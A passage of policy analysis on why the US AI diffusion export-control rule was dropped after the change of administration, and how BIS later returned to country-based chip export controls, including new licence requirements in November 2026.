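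The change of president is the simplest explanation for why the rule ended. If Kamala Harris had won the election, her administration would probably have kept the rule in some form and corrected it over time, as BIS did with the October 2022 controls. The comments due in May 2025 would then have gone to officials who wanted the rule to work. The same procedural objections would have applied, but they probably would not have ended the rule.

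The consultation that mattered most was with Trump's team. Estevez told CSIS that he had not spoken to the official transition team, though he had spoken to people he expected to hold important posts. The team was talking to career officials at the Commerce Department, and Secretary Gina Raimondo had spoken to Lutnick several times. It is not known how much any of them discussed the diffusion rule. An advance agreement from Lutnick to defend a version of it would have helped the rule more than a comment period or a letter of support from Brussels.

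Estevez defended the late rules partly by saying that new officials can lose months learning how to issue anything. He wanted to leave his successor no "hanging issues that they have to grapple with immediately". This was a sensible reason to finish rules that both parties supported, as the foundry rule shows. But the diffusion rule created such an issue, because Kessler had to decide within weeks of taking office whether to let a worldwide licensing system begin. Estevez recognised that it was different, calling it "a massive rule" that the new team might want to adjust.

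### Predictions of failure, and the controls that came back

Just Security, a law and policy website, predicted in January 2025 that the new administration would "almost certainly walk back or adjust elements of the rule", and mentioned a concerted lobbying campaign by industry. It added that if Trump's officials dropped the whole framework, they would soon need another way to close the gaps in controls on China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called the rule a "technocratic tour de force" but questioned the burden it placed on allies and partners.

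By September, Trump's trade policy was a further obstacle to any replacement. *Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025) quotes a former official who served in the first Trump administration and under Biden as saying that "export controls aren't in vogue", and reports the official's view that the administration would do little on them until it had settled most of what the president wanted on trade. This was an exaggeration, since the administration was still tightening some controls on chipmaking equipment at the time. But it fits the suspension of the affiliates rule two months later, and it suggests that the administration might have been willing to trade away even a diffusion rule with allied and industry support.

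The need that Just Security identified returned. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that the administration seemed ready to control chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand, and warned that smuggling would then move elsewhere, perhaps to India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. It thought officials might eventually tire of chasing smugglers from country to country and go back to something like tiers. In November 2026 BIS imposed licence requirements on five more countries, including Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil.

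BIS issued the new restrictions after a scandal, without waiting for consultation. McQue (2026) reported on them the day after BIS released the text, in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, with a photograph of the Singapore office of Megaspeed International, a data centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. Exporters now face one set of rules for arms-embargoed countries, another for countries that BIS considers risky, and few limits elsewhere. These groups resemble the three tiers of the diffusion rule, but there are no caps, and Poland and Portugal are in the least restricted group.
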